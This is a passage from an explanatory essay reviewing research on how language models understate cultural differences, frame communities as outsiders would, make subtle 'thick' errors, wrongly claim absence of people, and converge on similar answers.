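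The models' errors were also smaller in more developed societies. The correlation between a model's error and the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy, ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. More training text about rich countries could explain this. But more developed societies also tended to have norms closer to the average of all societies, and their respondents drew sharper distinctions between scenarios, both of which make a society easier to estimate. Adjusting for these two factors removed most of the link between development and error, and no clear link remained for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Development and sharp distinctions are so closely correlated in these data, though, that the adjustment can't conclusively separate their effects. Unusual norms still predicted larger errors in all four models after the adjustment, as the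 shrinkage analogy would suggest.

The models did little better at judging change over time. Twenty-six of the societies had taken part in a similar survey two decades earlier, so the researchers also asked for estimates for that time. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have given the right direction of change for 56 percent of scenarios. The models were right for between 46 and 65 percent, and only Gemini did better than that guess.

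### Local languages and the unnamed society

All of these prompts were in English, so the results might understate what the models had learned. For 16 societies and 30 scenarios, Eriksson and colleagues repeated the prompts in the language of the local survey, including Kinyarwanda for Rwanda. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12 and the missing spread shrank by 22 to 69 percent, but every model still compressed the differences.

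Greater spread between countries doesn't necessarily reflect more knowledge, because a model may just use the rating scale differently in Turkish than in German. That would make Turkey and Germany look further apart even if the model had no more information about either. The researchers therefore asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. The extra spread matched the survey better than the English answers had in only two of the four models.

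Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia gave a cleaner test, because respondents in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. On the researchers' scale, a model would score 1 if it fully recovered the measured differences between the two countries and 0 if it recovered none. The four models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. Their answers seem to reflect something of what people in Arab countries consider appropriate, but nothing useful about how Algerians differ from Saudis, even though both countries have newspapers, novels and tens of millions of people.

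Eriksson and colleagues also asked for ratings without naming a society. In three cases, the answers were closest to the same model's estimates for the United States. In the fourth, they were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The answers weren't especially close to Americans' actual survey responses, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest out of 90. So when no society is named, a model's ratings resemble its own estimates for Americans more than they resemble Americans' actual answers.

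### Compression in other surveys

Studies of values and morals mostly find that models understate how much people differ. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports that models tend to make moral differences between cultures look smaller than they are. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) placed model answers on a well-known map of the world's values. When models were asked to answer as a "typical person", their answers fell among the Catholic countries of Europe. Asking them to answer as someone from a particular country moved their answers toward that country, but not all the way. Those answers also varied less than those of real people from that country.

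*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared model estimates with a moral survey of 90,802 people in 48 countries. According to Dolan's *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* (2026), the models overestimated moral concern in countries such as the United States and Canada and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Compression alone would produce this pattern if non-Western respondents gave higher ratings than Western ones. The main tests used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, which are now old, and there is some evidence that models have improved since the earliest systems. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that many earlier or smaller models had near-zero or negative correlations with human judgments, while advanced ones did substantially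 better.

The models' best result comes from a study that gave them data. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) concerns how far people underestimate their compatriots' willingness to pay for climate action. Given social, economic and climate statistics for each of 125 countries, Claude produced estimates that correlated at 0.77 with the measured gaps between perceived and actual willingness. GPT and Gemini, given the same statistics, still underestimated the gaps in most countries. This is encouraging for retrieval where such statistics exist, but nobody publishes them for a clan or a valley.

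### Too little difference, and still too much

A short calculation suggests that trying to fix compression by telling the model to make societies differ more would usually backfire. The calculation uses averages that Eriksson and colleagues published, but they did not do it.

Call an estimator calibrated if its estimates are right on average. Whenever it places societies half a point above the mean, for instance, their true values average half a point above the mean. For any estimator, the true difference that goes with each point of estimated difference is, on average,

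r × (spread of the true values ÷ spread of the estimates)

where r is the correlation between the estimates and the truth. A calibrated estimator must make this expression equal 1, which happens only if the spread of its estimates, as a share of the true spread, equals r. An estimator that knows everything has a ratio of 1, and one that knows nothing should give every society the same number. Shrinkage with a well-chosen k is calibrated in this sense, so some compression is what an honest estimator with limited knowledge ought to show.

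GPT-5's correlation with the survey is 0.27, so its estimates should have about 27 percent of the survey's spread, but they have 49 percent. When GPT-5 places two societies one point apart, the survey difference averages about 0.55 points (0.27/0.49). Its estimates therefore understate the real differences between societies but still vary more than their accuracy justifies.

The effect of more spread follows from the same two numbers, the correlation r and the spread ratio s. The average squared error in placing societies relative to one another is 1 + s² − 2rs times that of an estimator that treats all societies as identical.

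| Estimator, with r = 0.27 | Spread ratio | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Treats all societies as identical | 0 | 100% |
| Calibrated | 0.27 | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 98% |
| Stretched to the real spread | 1 | 146% |

On a typical scenario, GPT-5's estimates of how societies differ are barely more accurate than assuming they don't. Increasing the differences between its answers until they varied as much as real societies do would make the estimates much less accurate, because most of the added differences would be in the wrong places.

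These figures are approximate, since both inputs are averages over 150 scenarios that vary widely. They also make GPT-5 look worse than a calculation that pools all scenarios. Eriksson and colleagues calculate that it recovers between 25 and 38 percent of a society's deviations from the average, depending on the region, while the two averages would imply about 13 percent. Their figure is probably higher because scenarios with large real differences weigh more in their calculation, and the models do better on those. The conclusion holds for an ordinary behavior such as talking, but may not hold for kissing. Correcting for noise gives GPT-5 a correlation of 0.32 and a spread of 0.54, which leaves about the same gap.

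### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model might compress because it lacks information about a society, or because the question fails to bring out information it has. Eriksson and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for small communities, because a better prompt can only help if the model has the information.

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, found that language models contain much knowledge of mythology that doesn't appear in their answers. They tested 18 open models on 27 roles, such as the sun god, in ten traditions from Greek to Finnish. When asked in English to name the right figure, the models succeeded 26 percent of the time on average. When choosing from ten figures with the same role in different traditions, they succeeded 67 percent of the time.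 A simple classifier, trained on a model's internal activity while it processed a figure's name and role, identified the tradition in 79 percent of cases.

The last figure is less impressive given that a classifier that saw only the letters of the names scored 60 percent. The spelling of a name like Väinämöinen strongly hints at the answer. The gap between choosing and naming is more convincing, although people also recognize more names than they can recall. When the models chose wrongly on Roman questions, they picked the Greek counterpart 49 percent of the time, so they borrow from a better-known neighbor here too.

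Rating scales may also cause some of the errors. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) examines why models rank countries backwards on some survey questions. One possible explanation is that they read the scale in the wrong direction. If so, their knowledge would be intact, and labeling the ends of the scale should fix the ranking. Eriksson and colleagues labeled the ends of their scale, and also tried a scale from 0 to 100 and a more direct question, but compression persisted in every model.

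Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help reliably. *CultureScope* (2025), which tested models on Spanish and Chinese culture, concludes that longer reasoning does not consistently make up for gaps in cultural knowledge. In the norms study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before every answer but compressed about as much as the two models that didn't appear to reason.

All of these tests involve cultures with large literatures. The Finnish epic is widely available, so a model that fails to name its heroes probably has knowledge of them that could be drawn out. When a custom appears in only three documents, or in none, a model that fails to describe it more likely lacks the knowledge.

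### Comparison with human outsiders

A model's estimate can be inaccurate and still be better than a reader's own guess. Most people couldn't say, for example, how Algerians and Saudis differ in their views on singing on a bus.

Evidence from the United States strongly favors the models. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 555 Americans on 555 scenarios. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average American rating than any participant did, and GPT-5 beat about 98 or 99 percent of them. GPT-4.5 still made some odd mistakes, such as rating reading in church at 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 9. Americans rated it 6.4, perhaps because they were thinking of hymnals.

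The comparison was somewhat unfair to the people, who gave their own opinions while the models predicted the average. Another study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed the models' advantage by having 320 people estimate the American averages. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. But people made different mistakes, so combining their estimates made them much more accurate, while combining the models' estimates helped little.

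The advantage shrinks outside the United States. Eriksson and colleagues compared each model with the respondents of each society, again using the respondents' own opinions. On average, the models beat from 46 percent of respondents (GPT-5.4) to 82 percent (Claude Opus 4.6). Across societies, the share ranged from 2 to 99 percent. A reader cannot tell whether a given answer is about a society where the models do well or badly.

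These respondents were all insiders, but the objection concerns outsiders. There doesn't seem to be a study in which ordinary people estimate everyday norms across many foreign societies, so nobody can yet say whether the models do better. Related research suggests that people would do poorly. Westerners tend to underestimate how much poorer developing countries are than their own, which is also a compression error. People misjudge even their compatriots. In *The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased*, Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues found that people in Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom underrated the values their compatriots held most dear and overrated the ones they cared less about.

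So a model could quite possibly beat the average outsider, but simple statistics may be harder to beat. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), four models predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey 14 to 22 percentage points less accurately than a plain lookup based on demographic data. However, the lookup needs a survey, which a barely observed community doesn't have.

Beating an outsider's guess is also a modest standard for a source that people consult by default. Someone who has never been to Algeria will often say so, and few people would cite that person's guess in an essay. Without a model, the student who wants to know about the kula would have turned to an encyclopedia, to Malinowski or, more rarely, to an islander. Nobody has compared the models with those sources on this kind of question.

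### Newer models and smaller communities

Developers have released stronger models since these tests. Eriksson and colleagues used several of them, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to help prepare their paper, but the newest models they tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No one seems to have published a test of later models on the same survey. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5, but it answered without reasoning first, so the comparison is weak evidence about the trend. Larger models retain more rare facts, so the correlations may well have risen.

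The tests also measured only parametric knowledge, without search. A chatbot with a search tool could look up the norms survey and quote the right number for Algeria. This would mostly solve the problem for the societies in the survey.

It would not help with the Trobriands, which are far smaller than almost any society in the survey and have no such table. Nobody has measured how much models understate the differences between Trobriand villages, or between the Trobriands and the neighboring islands of the kula ring. Such a measurement would first require survey answers from the islanders.

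## Outsider viewpoints and the errors that community members notice

A survey of Trobriand Islanders would show how far a model's estimates are from their own ratings, but not whether the model describes the things that matter to them. A chatbot can get every fact about the kula exchange right and still describe the islands as a tourist would. This is outsider framing, which presents a group as an object seen from elsewhere and focuses on what strikes a visitor.

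### What visitors write down

Visitors who write for readers at home concentrate on what those readers don't expect. A visitor to the Trobriands will describe the carved canoes but leave out that people slept, nagged their children and complained about the rain, because readers could guess that. A model trained on a hundred such accounts therefore learns a lot about canoes and little about everyday life.

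Visitors' accounts can give a very lopsided picture of how a community spends its time. Suppose a community dances in masks on 5 days a year and weeds its gardens on 200, and that out of 100 visitors' accounts, 90 mention the dance and 5 mention the weeding. Weeding is then forty times as common as dancing but gets one eighteenth of the mentions. A model trained on these accounts will probably learn about the festivals and costumes long before it learns what people do on an ordinary day.

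Careful observers make the same choice. Malinowski wrote in *Argonauts* that Trobrianders spent half their working lives in their gardens, yet the book is about the kula. His two volumes on gardening, *Coral Gardens and Their Magic*, came out thirteen years later and are much less famous.

Members who write for one another also leave out what everyone in the community knows. But they tend to mention daily life in passing, as when they write in a newsletter that a meeting has moved because of the yam harvest.

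### Interviews with locals

Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, tested whether models take the visitor's position when nobody asks them to. They wrote 400 prompts for each of ten countries, casting the model as a reporter interviewing local people and varying the interviewee's name, age, gender and occupation. Another model, chosen for its agreement with two human experts, then judged whether the reporter in each script came across as an insider or an outsider. They tested five models, and the table gives the lowest and highest results for half of the countries.

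| Country | Scripts with an outsider's stance |
|---|---|
| United States | 5–21% |
| India | 19–51% |
| China | 42–52% |
| Zambia | 53–68% |
| Papua New Guinea | 73–94% |

The Trobriands are part of Papua New Guinea, which had the highest share in every model. The words that set each country's scripts apart included "tribes" and "ceremonial" for Papua New Guinea, "lantern" and "piety" for China, and "inclusion" and "individualism" for the United States. Reporters in the American scripts asked what people thought, while those in the Chinese and Pakistani scripts tended to ask about tradition and how modern life was affecting it.

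An outsider's stance is sometimes appropriate. A reporter writing for foreigners, for example, should ask an islander to explain a ceremony. But English is an official language of both Papua New Guinea and Zambia, so a script in English isn't necessarily for foreign readers. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. One of the five was a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and the other four were small, with about seven or eight billion parameters.

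Stance also depends on the model. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models 376,000 questions from Reddit forums about seven countries. Of the three, Ministral was the most likely both to take an insider's stance and to generalize about groups.

Changing the stance seems fairly easy. When Wan and colleagues had models criticize and rewrite their own scripts, the gap between the United States and the other countries shrank by 61 percent on average. But a rewrite gives the model no new information about Papua New Guinea. Pawar and colleagues, whose judge rated tone, not accuracy, found that answers with an insider's stance were more likely to contain human touches such as empathy. An answer that sounds like a sympathetic local's but is no better informed than a visitor's could mislead readers more than one that sounds like a visitor's.

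### What residents emphasize

If outsiders exaggerate what is picturesque, residents should describe their own culture differently. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compared residents' descriptions with those of language models. It used a survey that asked people from nine countries, including Brazil, India and Japan, which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. A model sorted their answers into categories such as cuisine, sports and religious rituals. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku describe each culture, collected 425 answers per country from each model, and recorded which of 11 categories appeared.

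On average, 45 percent of residents' mentions concerned architecture and physical spaces, 14 percent concerned customs, and cuisine and values accounted for 7 percent each. The models spread their emphasis much more evenly. GPT-4o and Claude also matched residents' emphasis less closely in countries culturally further from the United States, though Gemini showed no such trend. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues connect the mismatch to the "tourist gaze", the sociologist John Urry's term for visitors' attention to whatever is exotic and easy to consume.

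Their data don't support this interpretation very well. Residents named buildings far more often than anything else, as most tourists would. One German respondent answered "Berlin wall", and one in France listed the baguette, the beret and snails. The even spread could also come from the counting method, which counted an answer fully toward every category it mentioned, so a long answer about Italy will count toward most of them.

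The three models' errors correlated at about 0.97, which the researchers take as evidence of a bias from similar training data. But they calculated each model's errors by subtracting the same survey figures from the model's figures. The survey figures vary widely, mainly because of architecture, so the errors will look alike whenever the models' own figures vary little. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a correlation of about 0.97 even if the models had only a nearly even spread in common and each figure was off at random by about two percentage points.

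The study shows that models don't reproduce residents' priorities. It also suggests that ordinary life can be left out even when community members write the text. People who answer a stranger's survey about their culture are also writing for outsiders, and many of them name landmarks.

### Economies, travel tips and people who need help

An outsider's view of a place can also focus on its economy rather than its festivals. In the first of two studies in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) had a model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities around the world, and crowdworkers marked the themes in each description. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions most often mentioned culture, such as art, museums and architecture, were Western. Nine of the ten with the fewest such mentions were in Africa or Asia. The pattern was roughly reversed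 for the economy, with African or Asian cities making up seven of the ten whose descriptions mentioned it most often.

This looks like the opposite of the ceremonies in the interview scripts, but both could arise because the model repeats whatever interested the people who wrote the most. Much of what foreigners write about Luanda is probably business news and development reports, while much of what they write about villages in Papua New Guinea is travel writing and ethnography.

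For the second study, Qadri and colleagues collected 280 answers to questions of the form "I like art. Which city should I visit?", covering seven interests. They divided the world into 22 regions, and the answers never named a city in eight of them. One of the eight was Melanesia, which includes the Trobriands. London was the only city recommended in Northern Europe, and Paris made up 94 percent of the recommendations in Western Europe. Southern Asia came up mainly for travelers interested in spirituality, and African cities mainly for those who wanted "authentic places".

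Some of this is harmless. When a question asks for one city, the answer can't cover the whole world, and few people would recommend Melanesia to someone who likes museums. The link between regions and interests is harder to excuse, because Dakar would also suit a traveler who likes museums.

*Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 500,000 very short stories that five older models wrote from prompts about Americans at school, at work and on dates. Only 9,710 of the stories referred to a character from outside the United States. Some prompts gave one character power over another, such as a doctor over a patient. In those stories, characters with minoritized nationalities were more than fifty times as likely to appear in the subordinate role as in the dominant one.

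The prompts explain some of that ratio. If a prompt asks for a story about an American doctor and a patient, the doctor's nationality is already fixed, and only the patient can easily be foreign. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 Nano write another 292,500 stories, in which people from 195 countries replaced the American. They report that the bias toward the United States persisted. However, only 172 of these stories contained a usable foreign character, so this check relies on a very small sample.

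*Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes another large collection, nearly 12,000 stories that Rettberg and Wigers had one model write about people of 236 nationalities. Almost all of them had the same plot, in which the main character settles a small local conflict by reconnecting with tradition. The model used this plot for well-documented nationalities too, so sparse documentation can't be the only cause.

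### The view from the capital

A government can also be an outsider. Starting in the 1950s, Chinese officials sorted the country's population into 56 recognized ethnic groups, and the names and boundaries they chose don't always match those that people use for themselves. Some of these groups have relatives in other countries, such as the Miao, who share a heritage with the Hmong in Southeast Asia. Text that follows the official categories tends to describe such a group only as a Chinese minority and leave out its relatives abroad.

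In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) studied nine of these communities. They asked models yes-or-no questions about ties across the border and separately gave them 11 open prompts about each community, in English and in Chinese. GPT-5.1 reduced the community to a single nation's minority in 10.1 percent of its English answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 62.6 percent of its Chinese answers. A model scored the answers, and community annotators who scored a sample of 144 mostly agreed with it.

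A model often confirmed a tie when asked directly and then left it out of its open-ended answer. Sun and colleagues found the same mismatch in three other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. More training text about the tie might not help much in these cases, because the model can already state it.

### Misportrayal and flattening

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that ordinary training makes models likely to do both. A model misportrays a group when it describes the group as outsiders see it rather than as its members see themselves, and flattens the group when it leaves out the variety among those members.

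They attribute misportrayal to the fact that text rarely states who wrote it. When a group's name appears, the author may well be an outsider. An islander writing to a cousin has no reason to use the term "Trobriand Islander", but an anthropologist may use it on every page. A model that has to write as a Trobriand Islander will therefore draw heavily on the anthropologist's writing.

To test this, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people and compared 16 identity groups in the United States, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Members answered open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. Other participants answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, also answered in the role of a member. The researchers used six measures to check whether each model's answers were closer to those of the members or the imitators,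 which makes 24 comparisons per group for each question.

On the question about life as a member, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 of 24 for non-binary people, and 23 of 24 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border.

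The result for White people suggests that misportrayal doesn't only affect marginalized groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race, so text that does mention it often comes from others. A further test supports their explanation. Names often appear on text that the person wrote, and when the researchers replaced a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers often moved closer to those of group members, though not all the way.

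The effect disappeared when participants and models judged whether a message was offensive, because people's identities made little difference to their answers on that task. All 16 groups are American, and most have written a great deal about themselves. Misportrayal is probably worse for a people described mostly by outsiders, but the study didn't test that.

Wang and colleagues' explanation of flattening is less convincing. They say the training penalty favors the likeliest text, which erases differences within a group. But that penalty is logarithmic, so it is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose 60 percent of a group's members would answer a question one way and 40 percent the other. A model that predicts those proportions has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that predicts 90 percent for the majority answer has an average penalty of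 0.98. Predicting text should therefore teach a model about the minority's answers, if the text includes them.

The flattening probably has other causes. The record may contain only the majority's view. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes post-training as a cause of one-dimensional portrayals. Readers also tend to ask only once, so even a model with perfect probabilities would give most of them the majority's view, and they wouldn't know there was another.

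### Thin and thick errors

Someone who has never been to Bangladesh can look up its capital but can't easily tell whether a story set there feels right. Geertz used the term "thick description" for accounts that convey what an act means to the people involved. *JuICE* (2026) applies the idea to errors, distinguishing thin ones, which are checkable mistakes of fact or language, from thick ones, which concern connotation, fit or missing context.

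In one example, a model writes a story set in Bangladesh and puts the character in a coffee shop. Bangladesh has coffee shops, so the detail isn't false, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another story, set in Indonesia, mentions jasmine as a pleasant smell in the city, but Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies. Neither story makes the place exotic. The coffee shop would suit almost any city and probably comes from text about somewhere else.

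For the *JuICE* dataset, three models wrote 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. Two native speakers from a group of 44 marked the errors in each answer, as did two stronger models. The researchers kept an error only if the people who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 errors, about seven per answer, and 40.5 percent of them were thick.

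English answers about Bangladesh had 5.4 errors on average, not many more than the 4.4 in answers about the United States. Answers in Bengali had 11.6, many of them simply language mistakes. These comparisons are rough because different people marked each country's answers, and some may have been stricter than others. Americans noticed thick errors too, which made up 70 percent of the errors they found in answers about the United States, perhaps because there were few language mistakes to distract them. So models make thick errors even about the country they have read most about, but millions of readers can recognize those errors.

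Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, and this works badly here. The researchers gave ten models the task of finding the errors and scored them with F1, which combines two rates:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged passages that really were errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the model flagged. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1, about 0.51, with precision of 0.46 and recall of 0.55. GPT-5.5 scored 0.50 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.44. No model found more than 48 percent of the errors that people had marked. Giving the models definitions and examples of thick errors helped them find more.

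The two models that marked errors for the dataset were also less sensitive than people to thick errors. Thick errors made up 46.5 percent of the errors that people found, 39.1 percent of those Gemini found and 24.0 percent of those GPT found. Developers who rely on such graders will tend to remove thin errors and leave thick ones. The answers will then look more reliable to outsiders, but community members will still find them wrong.

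### Recognizing an answer and using it

There is far more text about India than about the Trobriands, but Indian readers still find many errors in what models write. In *TALES* (2025), Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues had 108 people from 71 regions of India read 540 stories by six models in 14 languages. The readers marked 2,925 misrepresentations, and 88 percent of the stories had at least one. In the study's earlier group discussions and surveys, one participant objected to a story in which khakhra, a Gujarati snack, was freshly cooked for breakfast, because people normally buy it or keep it ready to eat. Misrepresentations were more common in languages with less text and in stories set on the outskirts of cities.

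The 88 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because a single spelling mistake or lapse in logic was enough for a story to count. A writer from Delhi might not do very well with a story about a village in Tamil Nadu either. The average of more than five marked passages per story is better evidence that the problem is serious.

Bhagat and colleagues then turned the marked errors into separate questions. Models answered 76.9 percent of them correctly in English and 59.8 percent in Indian languages. The researchers conclude that, for most of the errors, the models had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it when writing a story. This fits the finding about communities on China's border. But *JuICE*'s comparison of datasets lists the *TALES* questions as multiple choice, and a model can often pick the right option without being able to explain the custom.

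A benchmark about the Igbo, a people of some 30 million in southern Nigeria, shows how misleading multiple-choice tests can be. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) worked with Igbo speakers and linguists to write 296 questions in both English and Igbo. One question was how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. The wrong options included Western customs, customs of other ethnic groups and generalizations about Africa. Eight models also answered a sample of 59 questions in their own words, and native speakers scored 1,415 of these answers for accuracy, cultural detail, language and appropriateness.

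Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 99.0 percent of the time when everything was in English and 46.1 percent when everything was in Igbo. The English score was most likely so high because the wrong options were easy to rule out. The written answers severely lacked accuracy and detail even in English, so the model's difficulty was not only with the language. For most models, switching to Igbo mainly made the language and appropriateness of the written answers worse.

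The models tested included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They were not the strongest available when the benchmark came out in October 2026, and newer ones may do much better. Uzor and colleagues also had a model score the written answers. Its scores agreed with the native speakers' judgments of language quality but not of accuracy, so measuring any improvement will still require Igbo speakers.

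### When a missing record becomes a missing person

False absence is the error of claiming that something does not exist when only the record of it is missing. A model can make this error when it finds nothing about a group.

Several examples come from an experiment for the Instituto Alana, a Brazilian children's rights organization. In *Grandes Modelos de Linguagem e a Educação das Relações Étnico-Raciais*, Silva (2025) tested seven services: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Meta AI and two Brazilian ones, Maritaca AI and Amazônia IA. Silva collected the answers in September and October 2025, and the institute published the results in July 2026. In one prompt, Silva asked for a list for a high school class, with one musician from each Brazilian state and a short paragraph about each. Another prompt was for Black musicians, and a third was for Indigenous musicians. Each service answered every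 prompt five times.

The services made errors in 77.1 percent of the answers about musicians in general, 87.5 percent of those about Black musicians and all but one of those about Indigenous musicians. Amazônia IA placed Banda Eva, a group from Bahia, in the southern state of Santa Catarina and gave its home city as Curitiba, the capital of a different state. Meta AI's list of Indigenous musicians included Daiara Tukano, a visual artist.

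A single mistake in a list was apparently enough to count as an error, which makes the rates look high. Brazil has 26 states and a federal district, so a service that got each entry right 95 percent of the time would still make a mistake in about three quarters of its lists. The sample is also small, with 35 answers per prompt. The difference between musicians in general and Black musicians comes to three or four answers, which could be chance. The result for Indigenous musicians is harder to dismiss. Silva also scored doubtful cases leniently. For example, listing Caetano Veloso, who is from Bahia, under Rio de Janeiro, where he has lived, didn't count as an error.

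The contrast is clearer in how often the services claimed they could find nobody. They never claimed this about musicians in general, but 34 percent of answers about Black musicians in the South named nobody for more than half of the region's states. For Indigenous musicians, the rate reached 29 percent in the North and the South.

These claims differed in scope. Meta AI wrote that it had not found a specific Indigenous artist from Bahia, which may be true of its search, though Bahia has the second-largest Indigenous population of any Brazilian state. Amazônia IA made a claim about Brazil itself, writing that not all states have recognized Indigenous artists. A teacher who reads the second answer could reasonably conclude that there is nobody to look for.

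Whether silence in the record is good evidence of absence depends on coverage. Let p be the probability, before looking, that a state has at least one Indigenous musician, and c the probability that the record would mention such a musician if there were one. If the record contains nobody, the probability that nobody exists is

(1 − p) / (1 − p + p(1 − c))

Suppose, using invented values, that p is 0.95. If the record is nearly complete and c is 0.99, finding no such musicians raises the probability that there are none from 5 percent to 84 percent. If c is 0.3, it raises the probability only to 7 percent. Finding none is therefore strong evidence that none exist when the musicians would be famous, but weak evidence when the community is barely observed. A model that concludes such a community has no musicians of this kind because it found none is treating a thin record as a full one.

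Silva's other prompts show flattening and outsider framing too. Silva asked for lesson plans about the professions of the future, each with an example of a Brazilian professional, and the services named 23 different people in 35 answers. When the professional had to be Indigenous, they named only 8, and ChatGPT and Gemini both chose Sônia Guajajara, the minister for Indigenous peoples. When the professional had to be Black, two services included long-dead people such as Zumbi dos Palmares, who led a community of escaped slaves in the seventeenth century.

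Several of the services have changed models since then, so these rates may no longer hold. Penalizing every "not found" would be the wrong way to reduce false claims that something doesn't exist. Silva counts these statements as errors, but a carefully worded "not found" is more honest than an invention, and the same services also invented things. Asked for objects from Afro-Brazilian culture that could help teach mathematics, Amazônia IA described a nonexistent traditional straw toy called "Abacaxi de Palhaço", or clown's pineapple.

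## Why different prompts and models give much the same account

A student who doubts a chatbot's account of the kula can ask again in other words, or try a rival company's chatbot. The answers may match only because both chatbots learned from the same pages and went through similar training, but the match will still seem to confirm the account.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) measured how similar models' answers are when a request has no single right answer. They collected 26,070 such requests from real conversations, picked 100, and had each of 25 models answer every one 50 times. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists using a score that is 1 for identical answers and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

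When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in their descriptions of phone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores overstate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score high even if they express different ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported exceeded 0.8 roughly two to three times as often, so some of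 the effect is real.

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, and the rest were spread across many rarer comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Accounts of a community might be distributed in the same way. A model could still produce the rarer accounts, but someone who asks once would probably get the most common one.

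Neither study compares the models with people, who might also choose the river, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of those they received. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026) compares people's descriptions of places with those by language models, which is closer to describing communities. The human descriptions varied more, lying 0.734 from their common center on average, while the models' lay 0.391 to 0.418 from theirs. The models' descriptions were also more positive.

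### Where the sameness comes from

Many developers start from much the same web pages, so their models probably learn many of the same preferences before post-training begins. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested how easily later training can change them. The researchers took a small model that had only learned to predict text and trained it further on about a thousand example answers. One of these described time as a sandwich, made in the morning and eaten at noon. The model did not adopt this comparison, and 48 percent of its answers compared time to a river. It began to use the sandwich comparison only when the researchers repeated the example five to seven times.

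By contrast, training on a single example of a metaphor the model already favored made that metaphor much more common. Fortier and colleagues conclude that this kind of training reveals and strengthens existing preferences but rarely introduces new ones. If that also holds for facts about communities, a few good examples by islanders would do little to offset a hundred tourist accounts.

Post-training can narrow the answers in other ways. People who rate answers tend to prefer text that sounds familiar, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research that identifies this preference as a root cause of repetitive output. It also says that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one model's post-training data.

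Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of variety in several versions of Olmo 3, an open model. They had each version answer the same prompts 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One version lost 62 percent of its variety when trained on answers written by just two other models. Another, trained on a broader mix, had lost 38 percent by the same stage and lost a further 23 percentage points when trained on preferred answers. Both ended up with little more than a third of the original variety. Versions that skipped these stages and were trained only with rewards kept 93 percent on average, so large losses aren't inevitable.

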